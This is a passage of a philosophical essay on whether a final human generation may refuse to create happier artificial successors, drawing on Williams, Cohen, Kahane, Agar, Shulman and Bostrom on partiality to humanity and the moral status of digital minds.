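Most people don't believe in a duty to have children, so comparing a duty to create successors with it may not make the duty to create successors more plausible. Lillehammer describes a liberal view of reproduction on which people may have children or not, may adopt instead, and may have a child with a good life even when a different child would have had a better one, but may not have a child whose life is likely to fall below some minimum. This view would allow the ten to choose either END or ORDINARY. In *Population and Having Children Now*, Jan Narveson calls much the same attitude common sense. He thinks we have no general obligation to promote happiness, so people should have as many children as they want and can afford, if the children have decent prospects and nobody else is injured.

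Part of the explanation is the size of the burden. Pregnancy and childbirth are hard on a woman's body and sometimes dangerous, and parents commit themselves for decades. The kind of burden matters too. If Joe may keep his kidney because it is part of his body, a duty to become pregnant is harder still to accept, since it would require the use of a woman's body for longer, and for someone who doesn't yet need anything. Parents also have to love their children, which they can't do simply because they ought to.

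These reasons would not excuse the ten from every duty to create successors. If they could build the successors, or pay willing people to raise them, nobody would have to bear a child or become an unwilling parent. To refuse, they would then have to object to the cost itself, as someone might object to a tax.

A right to reproductive freedom would protect the ten only from interference. Kagan makes a similar point about sacrifices in general. Heyd had argued in an earlier book that requiring people to work constantly for the welfare of others is unjust. Kagan replied that society may be wrong to impose a sacrifice even on someone who ought to make it.

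Saul Smilansky takes a middle position in *Is There a Moral Obligation to Have Children?* (1995). He argues that under certain conditions many people have some moral requirement to try to have and raise children, but that this is rarely a strict obligation. He thinks the considerations in favour of having children usually only incline us towards it. Someone who agreed with him could say that the ten have a moral reason to create successors and would be somewhat at fault if they never considered it, but that a good enough reason of their own would excuse them. In COSTLESS, they would still have to find such a reason.

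Even people who think procreation is wrong may have trouble rejecting a duty to procreate. Global anti-natalists hold that all or nearly all procreation is impermissible, partly because they think harms matter in a way that benefits do not. Plackovic (2022), in *Why (Even) an Anti-Natalist Should Accept a Duty to Procreate*, argues that their assumptions support a duty to have children just as well. This could be because a lack of children can harm people too.

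Mulgan defended reproductive freedom on different grounds in his 2006 book *Future People*. As a rule consequentialist, he asks which moral rules would have the best results if nearly everyone in the next generation learned them. A rule telling every couple to have as many happy children as possible would be hard to teach and a heavy burden to follow. If people may decide for themselves, most will want children anyway, and those children will have parents who wanted them. Lillehammer explains that such theories can forbid radically worse reproductive choices without requiring people to always make the best one.

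That exception is awkward for the ten, because the rules that work best when people can have only human children may not be the best rules once they can have successors. ORDINARY would then look like a radically worse choice than COSTLESS. Lillehammer also doubts that impartial benefits can explain why people may favour their own. A father who rescues his child from a fire needs no better reason than that she is his child. If he added that the world goes better when parents save their own children, he would have "one thought too many". A couple who want human children might resent having to prove that their wish is good for the world.

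### Why a couple may refuse when a generation may not

Most people who think that a couple may remain childless would object if everybody did, as in Parfit's story of the thousand-year lives. Scheffler's multiplier, M, does not explain the difference. One person who raises one human descendant instead of ten successors saves herself 20 points and makes the world worse by 1,900. If all ten people do this, both figures are ten times as large, so M must be at least 95 to permit the choice in either case.

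The difference may come from diminishing value. Suppose we measure the value of the successors' lives by the square root of their total welfare, as in one version of Hong's theory. If nine people each raise ten successors and the tenth refuses, the score falls from about 141 to 134. If all ten refuse, it falls to zero. The joint refusal is nearly twenty times as bad as the single one, although only ten times as many people refuse. On the total view each successor matters equally, so diminishing value cannot explain the difference.

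People who act together might also be able to give up less. Suppose a person gives up 20 points if she raises ten successors alone, but only 10 if all ten people share the work. The cooperative version of COSTLY would be better than ORDINARY by 19,100, and the ten people would give up 100 in total, so the generation may refuse only if M is at least 191. If M is 100, each person may refuse to raise successors without help, but the ten may not refuse together, and none of them may refuse once the others have offered to share the work with her.

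Couples also rely on one another to have the children who will look after them all in old age. Anca Gheaus, who supervised Plackovic's thesis, has argued that people may have a collective duty to ensure that enough children are born to prevent the harms of depopulation. On such a view, one couple's choice seldom matters, because other couples will have enough children anyway. For the ten, such a duty would count against END but not ORDINARY.

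### Whose duty would it be?

Even if the ten ought to create successors, it doesn't follow that any particular one of them ought to raise some. If several strong swimmers see a child drowning, they ought to make sure that one of them saves her, but once somebody has gone in, the others may stay on the beach. Similarly, the ten might have a duty to make sure there are successors, but be free to leave the work to whoever minds it least.

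Suppose three of them volunteer to raise ten successors each. If the other seven have no descendants, total welfare is 6,740, far more than in ORDINARY, and no one has become a parent against her will. The volunteers lose 60 points in total, which would be 6 each if all ten people shared the loss equally. The other seven may have a duty to share it even if they have no duty to raise successors, since they would each lose less than a third as much as by raising successors, without any interference with their bodies or family lives.

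The case where nobody volunteers is harder. The ten could draw lots, but if the successors had to be born, the lottery would force women to bear children. They could choose the people who would lose least, but those people might reasonably object that being well suited to parenthood shouldn't oblige them to become parents. It could then be true that the ten ought to have created successors even though no particular person ought to have raised them. Each person might still be at fault for something smaller, such as refusing to discuss the problem or to help anyone who was willing.

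Some people might also refuse to do their share when others have agreed to do theirs. If five of the ten drop out, the remaining five would each have to raise twenty successors instead of ten to reach a hundred. The philosopher Liam Murphy has argued that people need not sacrifice more for the general good than they would have to if everyone did their part. If he is right, the five who agreed may stop at ten each. There would then be only fifty successors, and the five who dropped out would be to blame for the shortfall, unless 20 points was too much to ask of them.

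## May people refuse because they value humanity?

The ten cannot justify refusing COSTLESS by appealing to a prerogative to protect their own interests. But people care about more than their own welfare, and the ten might refuse because they want human beings to live after them. Shiller compares this kind of attachment to sexual or racial bias. If the comparison is right, the ten should try to overcome the attachment and cannot use it as an excuse.

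The philosopher Bernard Williams defended people's attachment to humanity in *The Human Prejudice*. He observed that Renaissance writers who celebrated humanity and Luther, who thought it hideously fallen, agreed that human beings were important in the scheme of things. Bertrand Russell, who dwelt on the smallness of the Earth, seemed to think they had hardly any importance. Williams thought they all made the same mistake by assuming that there is a cosmic point of view from which people matter or fail to matter. He argued that human beings are important to human beings, and that someone who gives them special consideration need not claim anything more.

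If so, the ten don't have to show that humans are better than the successors. Their critics might answer that the successors would be more rational or more self-aware. Williams asked why such properties should count when being human does not. If they count because we esteem them, being human should count too, since we also esteem human beings. If they count because it is "simply better" for the world to contain them, the critics are again judging from the cosmic point of view.

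This argument is weaker against a critic who appeals to welfare. Someone can think that a hundred lives at 200 would be good for those who live them without thinking that the universe would be pleased. Some utilitarians imagine an impartial observer who takes on all the suffering in the world. Williams replied that anyone who really did this would find it an unendurable nightmare and would want to annihilate the planet. Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Savulescu and the utilitarian Peter Singer both object that such an observer would also notice the happiness. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much consolation. He compares the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* where Alyosha refuses to make everyone happy if that required torturing one child. But we don't have to feel everybody's pain to judge that two people's pain is worse than one's, and the same seems true of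 happiness.

### Visitors from space

Williams imagined visitors from space who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams thought it would make perfect sense for the resisters to appeal to loyalty, like a people resisting assimilation by a larger one. He thought we already rely on this loyalty whenever we help someone because she is human, but we seldom notice it because no other creature on Earth can make the same appeal for its own species.

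Williams then supposed that the visitors, who know our history well, conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. People who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If they hesitated, they could not be sure they weren't giving in to one more prejudice. He thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Singer, whom Grau quotes, answered that he would be on the side that does what is right.

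The visitors would remove people who are already alive, while in COSTLESS the ten live out their lives undisturbed. Someone could fight the visitors to save their neighbours without caring who lives on Earth a century later, so the story of the visitors supports loyalty to living humans better than loyalty to a line of descendants. In another respect, the ten have a stronger case than the resisters, because the visitors exist and might have claims of their own, whereas successors who are never created have none.

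The story also doesn't show how much good a loyal person may turn down. Williams said that people can reasonably argue about the merits of group loyalty, and that lies and violence often go with it. Grau argues that being human can matter morally, but he does not try to say when or how much.

### Is it like racism?

Williams thought special concern for humans had a different structure from racism and sexism. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom said only that someone was black, and instead made false claims about intelligence or character. But "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own.

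According to Grau, Savulescu replies that this is an accident, because a racist could treat race as a basic reason too. Savulescu and two colleagues have also suggested that we have never had to defend our preference for humans because only humans can understand it, and they all belong to the favoured group. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice, and admitted the difference didn't prove that the preference for humans was innocent. His answer is fair to Williams, but it doesn't give the ten the defence they need.

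Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary. Being human, he says, just means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed, and neither matters morally. If we discovered that half of the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't care much. Grau agrees, but thinks this shows only that the biologist's concept of a species is the wrong one. The ordinary concept of a human being is older than genetics and would include our silicon neighbours.

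Grau's answer saves the concept but makes the ten's refusal harder to justify. If silicon neighbours are human because they have always lived among us as people do, then silicon children whom the ten brought up might be human too, and loyalty to humanity would then be no reason to refuse to create them.

The ten could say instead that racism, unlike their refusal, has victims. That difference is important, but it may not be enough. If a generation used embryo selection to ensure that no more children of a certain race were born, the policy would be vile even though the missing children would never exist to be its victims. The best explanation may be that the policy would insult and injure living members of that race, whereas the ten cannot insult successors as long as there are none. But someone might think that race is a bad reason for preferring one future population to another even when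 nobody is insulted. The ten would then have to explain why humanity is a better reason.

### A preference for one's own kind

Some people think they can refuse without an explanation. In *why i am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She opposes artificial successors because she prefers her own kind, a preference she says is biologically hardwired. She likewise prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and would not kill or sterilise her relatives to replace them with kinder and happier people.

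A commenter replied that having an innate drive is different from endorsing it. He said he also had an innate urge to hurt people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. Somebody objected that such urges undermine our other aims, while a preference for humans doesn't have to. The commenter answered that in his case the preference did, because he also wanted happiness and variety in every form, and a world reserved for humans would have less of both. He added that people might come to love successors as they love their grandchildren, though he would want to meet some before accepting them.

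Others defended Panickssery by arguing that ultimate preferences need no justification, and that minds that never exist have no preferences to frustrate. This may be enough to permit a refusal, but it can't show that anyone ought to refuse, because a person who would rather have successors has an ultimate preference too. Panickssery herself said it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to their own.

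Her comparison with killing relatives is too favourable to her, since replacement in COSTLESS kills nobody. A closer comparison is with Sparrow's couple, who could implant a stranger's embryo with better prospects than their own. Most people think the couple may have their own child instead, and this is better evidence for the ten than the case of the relatives. But it is evidence about only one family, in a world where other families choose differently.

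If evolution explains why people favour humans, psychology may explain why others welcome successors. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that people find the risks of artificial intelligence painful to think about, and can relieve the pain by coming to see our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Each side can explain the other's belief this way, but a belief may be true whatever led people to hold it.

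### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen came closer to giving a reason. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) explain in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* that he defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that exist, even when something of greater value could replace them. Suppose we could build a finer Great Pyramid, but only by demolishing the existing one. On Cohen's view, the value of this particular pyramid might be reason enough to leave it standing. He called this "particular valuing". He also described "personal valuing", in which a thing matters because of its relation to the person who values it. For example, a family might keep a battered dining table because a relative they loved had built it.

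Cohen thought we could value humanity in both ways, because human beings have a certain kind of value and also "are us". He would not have wanted genetic engineers to remove all our bad features, even envy, because he thought our faults are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish.

It isn't obvious what the ten would be keeping if they refused. In COSTLESS, they live just as long either way. Neither the human descendants in ORDINARY nor the successors exist yet, so a bias towards existing things doesn't favour the descendants as individuals. The ten have to say that humanity itself is the existing thing, and that it survives through new members as a college survives through new students. In Cohen's example of a college, a professor opposes taking doctoral students, though they would improve the teaching, because teaching only undergraduates is part of the college's identity.

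Pugh and colleagues raise the worry that this outlook is only status quo bias, a preference for things as they are. We can test this by reversing the example. If the world already contained a hundred successors at 200 and no humans, hardly anyone would propose replacing them with ten humans at 80. Cohen could agree, since particular valuing protects whatever valuable thing is already there, but this means it would protect the successors just as well as it protects us. Only personal valuing favours humans as such, and it does so only when humans are doing the valuing.

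Cohen also accepted that a large enough gain could justify a replacement, though he thought we should still mourn what we had lost. So a person with his outlook could refuse COSTLESS or choose it with regret. The right choice depends on whether thirteen times as much welfare is a large enough gain, which the bias alone doesn't settle.

### Partiality to a species

The same three philosophers try to give the idea a stronger defence in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016). They think it hopeless to argue that human nature has special value in itself, because blind evolution produced it. They start instead from the partiality that most people accept within families. If your brother is drowning on one side of a pier and two strangers on the other, you may save your brother, but you may not save one stranger over two because he is of your own race.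 A defence of partiality to humanity therefore has to show that shared humanity is more like a family tie than like shared race.

They borrow Thomas Hurka's account of patriotism, on which partiality to a group depends partly on the history its members share and partly on how much good the group has produced. A former SS soldier shares a history with his comrades, but it is an evil one, so he has no reason to favour them. A perfect copy of your wife would have all her good qualities but no history with you. Most fellow citizens never meet, yet together they may have created a good such as a national health service, which Hurka thinks can justify a weaker partiality. Humanity has produced science and art, and only humans have shared the history in which our distinctive capacities developed.

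Kahane and colleagues use a burning building to show that this kind of partiality has limits. If you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person, you should save the extraterrestrial. If the human is conscious, it seems you may save the human, because partiality can break the tie between two persons with equal claims. They think a stronger form of partiality might permit us to save humanity rather than a more valuable alien civilisation, at least up to a point.

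The ten would need the stronger form. The hundred successors would have 20,000 points of welfare between them and the ten human descendants 800, so partiality would have to let the ten people count each point of a descendant's welfare at least 25 times as much as a successor's. Saving a brother instead of two strangers requires counting his welfare only twice as much as a stranger's, and loyalty to a species is surely weaker than loyalty to a brother. Even if the ten could create only ten successors, they would have to count a descendant's welfare 2.5 times as much. McMahan, whom the three philosophers cite, thought that species membership could at most justify doing "marginally more" for our own kind.

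Kahane and colleagues answer that even a weak partiality to humanity could give us reason to refuse to create "post-humans" who would make the world better. A being who is never created suffers no harm, they argue, so there may be no one with a claim against our refusal. They credit Robert Adams with a similar suggestion in 1979, that we may prefer humanity's continuation to its replacement by a more excellent species.

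This answer fails if, as Parfit thought, the good that the successors would receive is a reason to create them, because a tie-breaker is far too weak to outweigh that reason. So partiality to humanity is a sufficient defence only for people who already think the impersonal reason to create successors is weak, since others can accept the partiality and still condemn the refusal.

Partiality might also require the ten to refuse. Many people think you would wrong your brother by leaving him to drown, and Kahane and colleagues mention views on which saving the human from the fire is obligatory. But the brother and the human in the fire already exist and can be let down. If all ten members of the last human generation preferred to be followed by successors, it is hard to see which living person they would be betraying. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that the ten may favour humanity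 than the claim that they must.

### A reason to help humanity survive

Frick thinks there is a moral reason to keep humanity going. Without one, his claim that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy would seem to imply that extinction doesn't matter. Jonathan Glover imagined a case like Parfit's thousand-year lives, in which a drug would leave everyone infertile but blissful. Glover thought it would be wrong for everyone to take the drug, but Frick cannot object on the grounds that it would prevent many happy lives.

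Frick argues instead that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just for its usefulness to somebody. People often say the same of languages, cultures and animal species, and spend a great deal on preserving them. Frick thinks that valuing such things properly involves wanting them to last. He quotes an unpublished remark of Cohen's that one can decide to value something until a better one comes along, but can't decide to cherish it in the same way.

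James Lenman objected that if humanity's special qualities were a reason for it to exist for longer, they would also be a reason for there to be more people at any one time. Nobody thinks that the white rhino's value requires as many white rhinos as possible. Frick replies that we can cherish or protect a thing without wanting more of it. For example, we can want Aboriginal culture to survive in Australia without wanting it to have as many members as possible, and we don't regret that there were no humans in the age of the dinosaurs.

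The argument gives the ten a moral reason against END, which Frick's account of creating people seemed to leave them free to choose. The reason isn't conclusive, since he accepts that it would lapse if future lives were too bleak to be worth living. If humanity would die out in COSTLESS, they also have a reason to prefer ORDINARY, and because that reason is moral, it might make refusing the successors a duty. It competes with the strong reason Frick thinks people have to create the happier person once they have decided to create someone, and he doesn't compare the two.

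Cherishing is a response to things that already exist, and this helps the ten. The successors might have everything that Frick lists as giving humanity its value, such as language, art and a sense of history. They would then have final value too, and once they existed there would be reason to preserve them. But a reason to preserve valuable things isn't a reason to make new ones, just as people who work to save a dying language needn't want anyone to invent another.

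### Would the successors carry humanity on?

All these defences assume that humanity ends when the last human dies. Frick himself gives a reason to doubt this. He imagines that each human generation lays eggs and vanishes without trace before the eggs hatch. The species survives, but parents never know their children, and there are no traditions or memories of earlier people, so much of what we mean by "humanity" is gone.

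In the reverse case, the successors grow up with the ten, learn their languages, finish their books and tell their own children about them. The human species dies out, but the successors have most of what the egg-layers lack. If Frick's reason is to preserve what makes humanity valuable, they would preserve a good deal of it. The ten could insist on biological descent, and Kahane and colleagues include biological history in what humans share. But families do not treat descent as essential. Parents are as partial to an adopted child as to any other, and the child becomes part of the family's history by living in it.

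So the case for refusing is strongest when the successors would have no interest in anything humans had made or cared about, because creating them would then replace humanity in nearly every sense. If they would inherit our culture and values, the ten would mainly be objecting to their bodies, and Shiller's comparison with racism becomes harder to answer. Since the ten may be able to decide what the successors are like, they could often meet their own objection by creating successors who would inherit our culture and values.

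The speed of the change also matters. Kahane and colleagues compare humanity with a person. On one account, overlapping chains of memories and intentions make her the same person throughout her life, even if she no longer remembers her childhood. A species could likewise change completely but gradually, without breaking the continuity that makes partiality reasonable. They conclude that partiality lets us resist sudden and radical transformations, but gives us no reason to keep humanity exactly as it is. If each generation after the ten lived 20% better than the one before, the fifth new generation would reach about 199 points, and no one would have to accept strangers in place of children at any step. Someone who refuses COSTLESS out of partiality would then have no objection to reaching almost the same level of welfare a few generations later.

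Even if human descendants lived alongside the successors, someone who cherished humanity could fear that the successors, like Williams's visitors, would run things so much better than people that human ways of life would gradually disappear under their kindly management. But this objection concerns how the successors might treat human beings, and the ten could withdraw it if they had good reason to expect the successors to leave people alone.

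## Is what successors could later claim from us a reason not to create them?

A successor who never exists has no complaint against the ten. Once successors exist, they can make claims like anyone else, and their claims might be stronger than those of the people who created them. So the ten might refuse because they fear what they would later owe, which is a reason unrelated to loyalty.

This problem is easy to miss in COSTLESS because the numbers describe whole lives. The ten end up with 80 points each only if they never have to give anything up for the successors. Suppose they create the successors and then find that giving up half of their own welfare would raise each successor from 200 to 210. The ten would lose 400 points and the successors would gain 1,000. The total view favours this transfer, and so does prioritarianism with square roots, though not with logarithms. If the ten would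 have a duty to make the transfer, they would be choosing between ORDINARY, where they have 80 points each, and a future with successors where they have 40.

A successor could have a stronger claim to resources than we do, either because she would gain more from them or because her interests count for more than ours even when the gain is the same. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call the first kind of being a super-beneficiary and the second a super-patient.

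### Beings who gain more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which artificial minds might turn resources into welfare more efficiently than humans do.

| Route | Why digital minds might gain more |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | Copying software is quick, so they could soon outnumber humans |
| Cost of living | They need no food or medicine, and virtual goods are cheap |
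| Subjective speed | Fast hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into one |
| Hedonic skew | Designers could leave out the boredom that cuts human pleasures short |
| Hedonic range | They might feel pleasures that no human brain can produce |
| Inexpensive preferences | They could want things that are easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars |
| Preference strength | They might want things more strongly than humans can |
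| Objective goods | They could have more knowledge, deeper friendships and greater achievements |
| Mind scale | Minds much larger or smaller than ours might yield more welfare for their cost |

Some of these routes matter only on particular theories of well-being. Preference strength is the most doubtful, since there is no agreed way to compare how strongly two beings want something. On hedonic range, Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution would have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Designers would not have to reproduce that imbalance. But super-beneficiaries could exist even if most of the routes failed, because easy copying and low living costs matter on almost any theory.

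Shulman and Bostrom show that such beings create problems for ordinary political principles as well as for utilitarianism, the target of Nozick's utility monster. Suppose a state pays everyone a basic income because machines have taken their jobs. If digital minds qualify too and keep multiplying, an equal payment will eventually fall below what a human needs to live. If the state instead spends its money where it does the most good, it will buy a digital mind another year of life before it buys a human another day. The state could prevent this only by favouring humans or by limiting how fast digital minds reproduce. Equal voting rights raise the same difficulty, since a large digital majority could rewrite the laws on tax and property.

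Individual rights also presuppose that we can count individuals. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines "fission-fusion monsters", artificial persons who divide and merge at will. If one of them split into a thousand just before an election and merged again afterwards, it would be hard to say how many votes it should have had.

In an earlier blog post, *How Much Should We Give a Joymachine?* (2025), Schwitzgebel put the problem on a domestic scale. His joymachines have pleasures a hundred times as intense as ours, a hundred times as fast and in a hundred times as many parallel streams, so they can feel a million times as much pleasure per second. Hum is otherwise as much like a human as possible, and works as an accountant. Sum, Hum's pet, has little mental life besides a buzz of pleasure. A $10 gift card buys either of them ten seconds of joy, equivalent to about sixteen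 weeks of continuous human joy. (Schwitzgebel's own figure is three thousand human lifetimes, far more than a factor of a million would give.)

A neighbour might give Hum and Sum the same presents as everyone else, or a little more because they enjoy presents so much. Or she might give them $100 a day, which would make someone on a good salary give up luxuries but wouldn't cause real hardship. A strict maximiser would spend all her savings on them, while a prioritarian might give them nothing, since they already have so much joy. Schwitzgebel doesn't choose between these answers, and he expects our intuitions to shift if we ask instead about rescues, public spending or which beings to create.

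The example suggests that a greater capacity for joy doesn't automatically give someone a right to our money. But the example is about gifts, which nobody can demand. The claim to a basic income is harder to dismiss, because the digital minds ask only for what everyone else already gets.

### Beings who count for more

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that a being has moral status if it or its interests matter for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Beings with the same status may still need different treatment. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) explains that a being's status rises only when we owe it a type of consideration we did not owe it before. For example, chimpanzees who acquired an adult human's autonomy and practical rationality might gain what we now call human rights.

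Could technology raise a being's status above a person's? The argument that it could runs as follows:

1. Persons have their status because of a mental capacity, such as the capacity to act for reasons and hold one another to account.
2. This capacity has no upper limit.
3. A large enough increase in it would bring a higher status.
4. Technology could produce an increase that large.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan rejected the third step in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treated personhood as a threshold with no higher moral status above it. Some people reason much better than others, but we don't think they matter more, so he expected greater powers of reasoning to produce an enhanced person, not a being with a higher moral status. He allowed that we might lack the imagination to see what a higher threshold would be, but he found the idea unconvincing without some account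 of it.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, answers with a distinction between strong and weak thresholds, which he takes from Thomas Douglas. No improvement above a strong threshold changes status. Moderate improvements above a weak threshold don't change it either, but much larger ones could. A language school uses weak thresholds when it puts students with somewhat different abilities in the same intermediate class. If "moderate" covers the whole range of human ability, the equality of human persons is compatible with either kind of threshold.

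People might also doubt that any being could have more protection than a person, since we already regard persons as inviolable. Agar borrows McMahan's reply that inviolability comes in degrees. It might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town, so persons are not absolutely inviolable. But it might be wrong to sacrifice a "post-person", Agar's term for a being with higher moral status than persons, even to save a town.

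Agar admits that he can't say what capacity would give post-persons their moral status. He thinks we should expect this, because anyone who really understood their kind of reasoning could do some of it, and so would already be a post-person. He instead argues by induction from the statuses we already know. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Since practical reason could improve far beyond our level, he thinks it would be surprising if there were no status above ours.

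Three cases are a small sample, and rocks, which have no moral status, add little to it. Each step up in status that we know of also involves a new kind of capacity. Sheep, unlike rocks, can feel, and persons, unlike sheep, can hold each other to account. This gives us some reason to expect a new status if a new kind of capacity appears, but little reason to expect one from better practical reasoning alone. Agar says we should defer to sincere beings who understand morality better than we do, as weak students of mathematics defer to strong ones. But post-persons would be judging their own privileges, whereas mathematicians usually gain nothing by proving a theorem.

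Two other views would deny the successors a higher status. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012) describes David DeGrazia's Interests Model, on which all sentient beings have the same status, but we owe more to those with more or stronger interests. This model rules out super-patients but allows super-beneficiaries. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) suggests that radical enhancement might even lower a being's status, because enhanced beings could control their own mental states and would be less vulnerable than we are. A successor who could switch off her pain would need our help less, but she might still benefit more from our resources than we would.

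In *What Do We Owe the Gods?* (2009), Savulescu asked whether enhanced beings would have a higher moral status than ours. The essay is part of his dispute with Bernard Williams over loyalty to humanity. Patrone defends Williams in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013), but considers Savulescu's attack the most thorough that Williams has received. If Savulescu is right that belonging to our species has no moral importance in itself, we cannot deny enhanced beings a higher status just because we are human. We would have to judge them by the kind of features that we think give us a higher status than sheep, and they might rank above us.

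### Agar's case against creating them

Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons even if they always treated people exactly as people deserve, because creating them would reduce the protection people deserve. At present we may sacrifice a person in a supreme emergency, when many others would otherwise suffer terrible harm, but not for a supreme opportunity, such as the chance to develop a wonderful medicine through a lethal experiment. Yet we do carry out lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Agar concludes that post-persons might be entitled to do the same to us, and might find many more uses for human brains and bodies than we can imagine.

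Agar considers two explanations of why we may not kill one person to benefit others. The first is that something about the person herself protects her, such as her capacity for practical reason, which she would keep whoever else existed. The second is that no one involved has a higher status than she does, in which case she would lose her protection when post-persons arrived. Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits the fact that we may feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys for the sake of people. However, the first explanation fits those facts equally well. Carrots and monkeys lack practical reason, so we can't infer from how we may treat them how beings who have it may be treated. If the first explanation is correct, a post-person might have priority over us for a scarce medicine, but would have no right to kill us to make it.

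Agar's argument also depends on his claim that people would get too little in return. Experiments on rhesus monkeys may help to cure Parkinson's disease, but doctors would treat every human patient before offering an expensive cure to a monkey. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that we should instead ask how animals would fare if people always treated them justly, because Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us, whereas people often mistreat animals. Douglas thinks justice might require generous compensation. Ingmar Persson, in a reply quoted in Catholic Exchange's *Dangerous*, goes further and expects people to benefit in the long run from living with morally wiser beings who could help them avoid catastrophe.

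Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if it left people worse off. He imagines a world with all of today's animals but no people. A godlike observer must decide whether to add people, who would often have rich lives but would make life worse for the animals. It isn't clear that adding people would be wrong. If the value of their lives could justify harming the animals, the value of post-persons' lives might justify harming us.

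Readers belong to the species that gained from the decision in this example, so the observer's choice may look easier to them than it is. The example also assumes that good lives give us a reason to create those who would live them. Agar can deny this, but denying it seems less natural when the alternative is a world in which nobody ever reads, jokes or falls in love.

In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), Douglas argues that Buchanan's answer to worries like Agar's fails. Douglas's own answer is that ordinary humans might have less immunity from harm once beings with higher status existed, but the overall distribution of immunity need not be worse. For example, each of the hundred successors might be better protected than any human has ever been. That would answer someone who objected that the world would contain too little protection. But one of the ten would be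 objecting to losing her own protection, and the successors' greater protection would do little to answer that.

### Refusing first and yielding later

If Agar is right, the ten may refuse to create post-persons, but would have to yield to them once they existed. The successors' interests could not oblige the ten to do anything before the successors existed, but would outweigh the ten's own interests afterwards. Frick's comparison with promises shows how both claims could be true, even if they seem inconsistent, since a promise that nobody had to make can still be a burden to keep.

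People who believe in impersonal reasons to create happy beings cannot separate the two stages so easily. Suppose each point of the successors' welfare counted double because of their status. COSTLESS would then be worth 40,800 instead of 20,800. The status that let the successors demand more from the ten would also strengthen the reason to create them. So Agar needs something close to the procreation asymmetry to conclude that the ten may refuse. He asserts that we have no obligation to create post-persons, but he doesn't argue for it.

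Creating a successor also differs from making a promise, which binds only the person who makes it. If I create a being with strong moral claims, everyone else has to respect those claims too, including people who objected to creating it. Agar compares this with climate change. If a warmer world has too little food and officials share it out fairly, a starving man has no complaint against the officials, but he can still complain about the people who caused the shortage. Similarly, people could not complain about post-persons who justly sacrificed them, but they could complain about whoever had created the post-persons.

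Someone can plausibly wrong us by placing us under a duty to others. Suppose a captain brings two hundred hungry passengers to an island that can comfortably feed only its ten inhabitants. The islanders ought to share their food, but they may ask the captain why he came. If he had rescued the passengers from a sinking ship, he would have a good answer. A person who creates successors has rescued nobody, so she would have to appeal to the good lives they will have. Our complaint against her is therefore weaker the more creating happy beings matters, and weakest if it matters as much as saving people.

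Having children also places duties on other people, who must share schools and hospitals with them, but hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the neighbours. The burden on each neighbour is small, and children grow up to support others. The ten would have a serious complaint only if the successors' claims were much heavier or the creators could have carried the burden themselves. In the earlier transfer, each of the ten loses half her welfare, which seems heavy enough to justify a serious complaint. But if all ten had agreed to create the successors knowing they would lose this much, none of them could complain about the others.

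Humans born later would have a weaker case, because they might not have existed without the decision to create successors. They could say they were badly treated only if the treatment was unjust, and Agar assumes it would not be.

The ten would not owe the successors any less for having made them. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, so a being's origin doesn't lower it. They also think we would owe artificial beings more because we created them, much as parents owe more to their own children than to strangers.

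However, people who yield need not give up everything. In the transfer, Scheffler's prerogative would let the ten keep what they have if M were at least 1.5, because the outcome would improve by 600 points, which is 1.5 times the 400 they would lose. Anyone who thought they could refuse COSTLY with M at 95 must think they could refuse this too. But the prerogative only allows people to decline to give, and on Scheffler's theory the successors would still be permitted to take the 400 points by force. To be safe from that, the ten would need rights that even much better-off beings had to respect.

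A different worry arises if nobody knows whether the successors are persons. Schwitzgebel advises against creating artificial minds whose status is open to reasonable doubt. Suppose there is a 15% chance that such a mind is a person. If we treat it as our equal, we may let humans die to save what is probably an ordinary machine, but if we treat it as property, we may be keeping slaves. Giving it 15% of a person's weight means saving one human over six such minds, but seven such minds over one human, which still badly oppresses them if they are persons. Unlike Agar's argument, this one gives the ten a reason to wait until they can be sure what the successors are.

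### Settling the terms in advance

The ten could try to protect themselves by setting the terms on which they create successors. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It may also be more than 90% as desirable for humans as having everything themselves, because digital minds could produce so much wealth that even a tiny share would leave people very rich. Hong's square-root formula can give humans a similar share.

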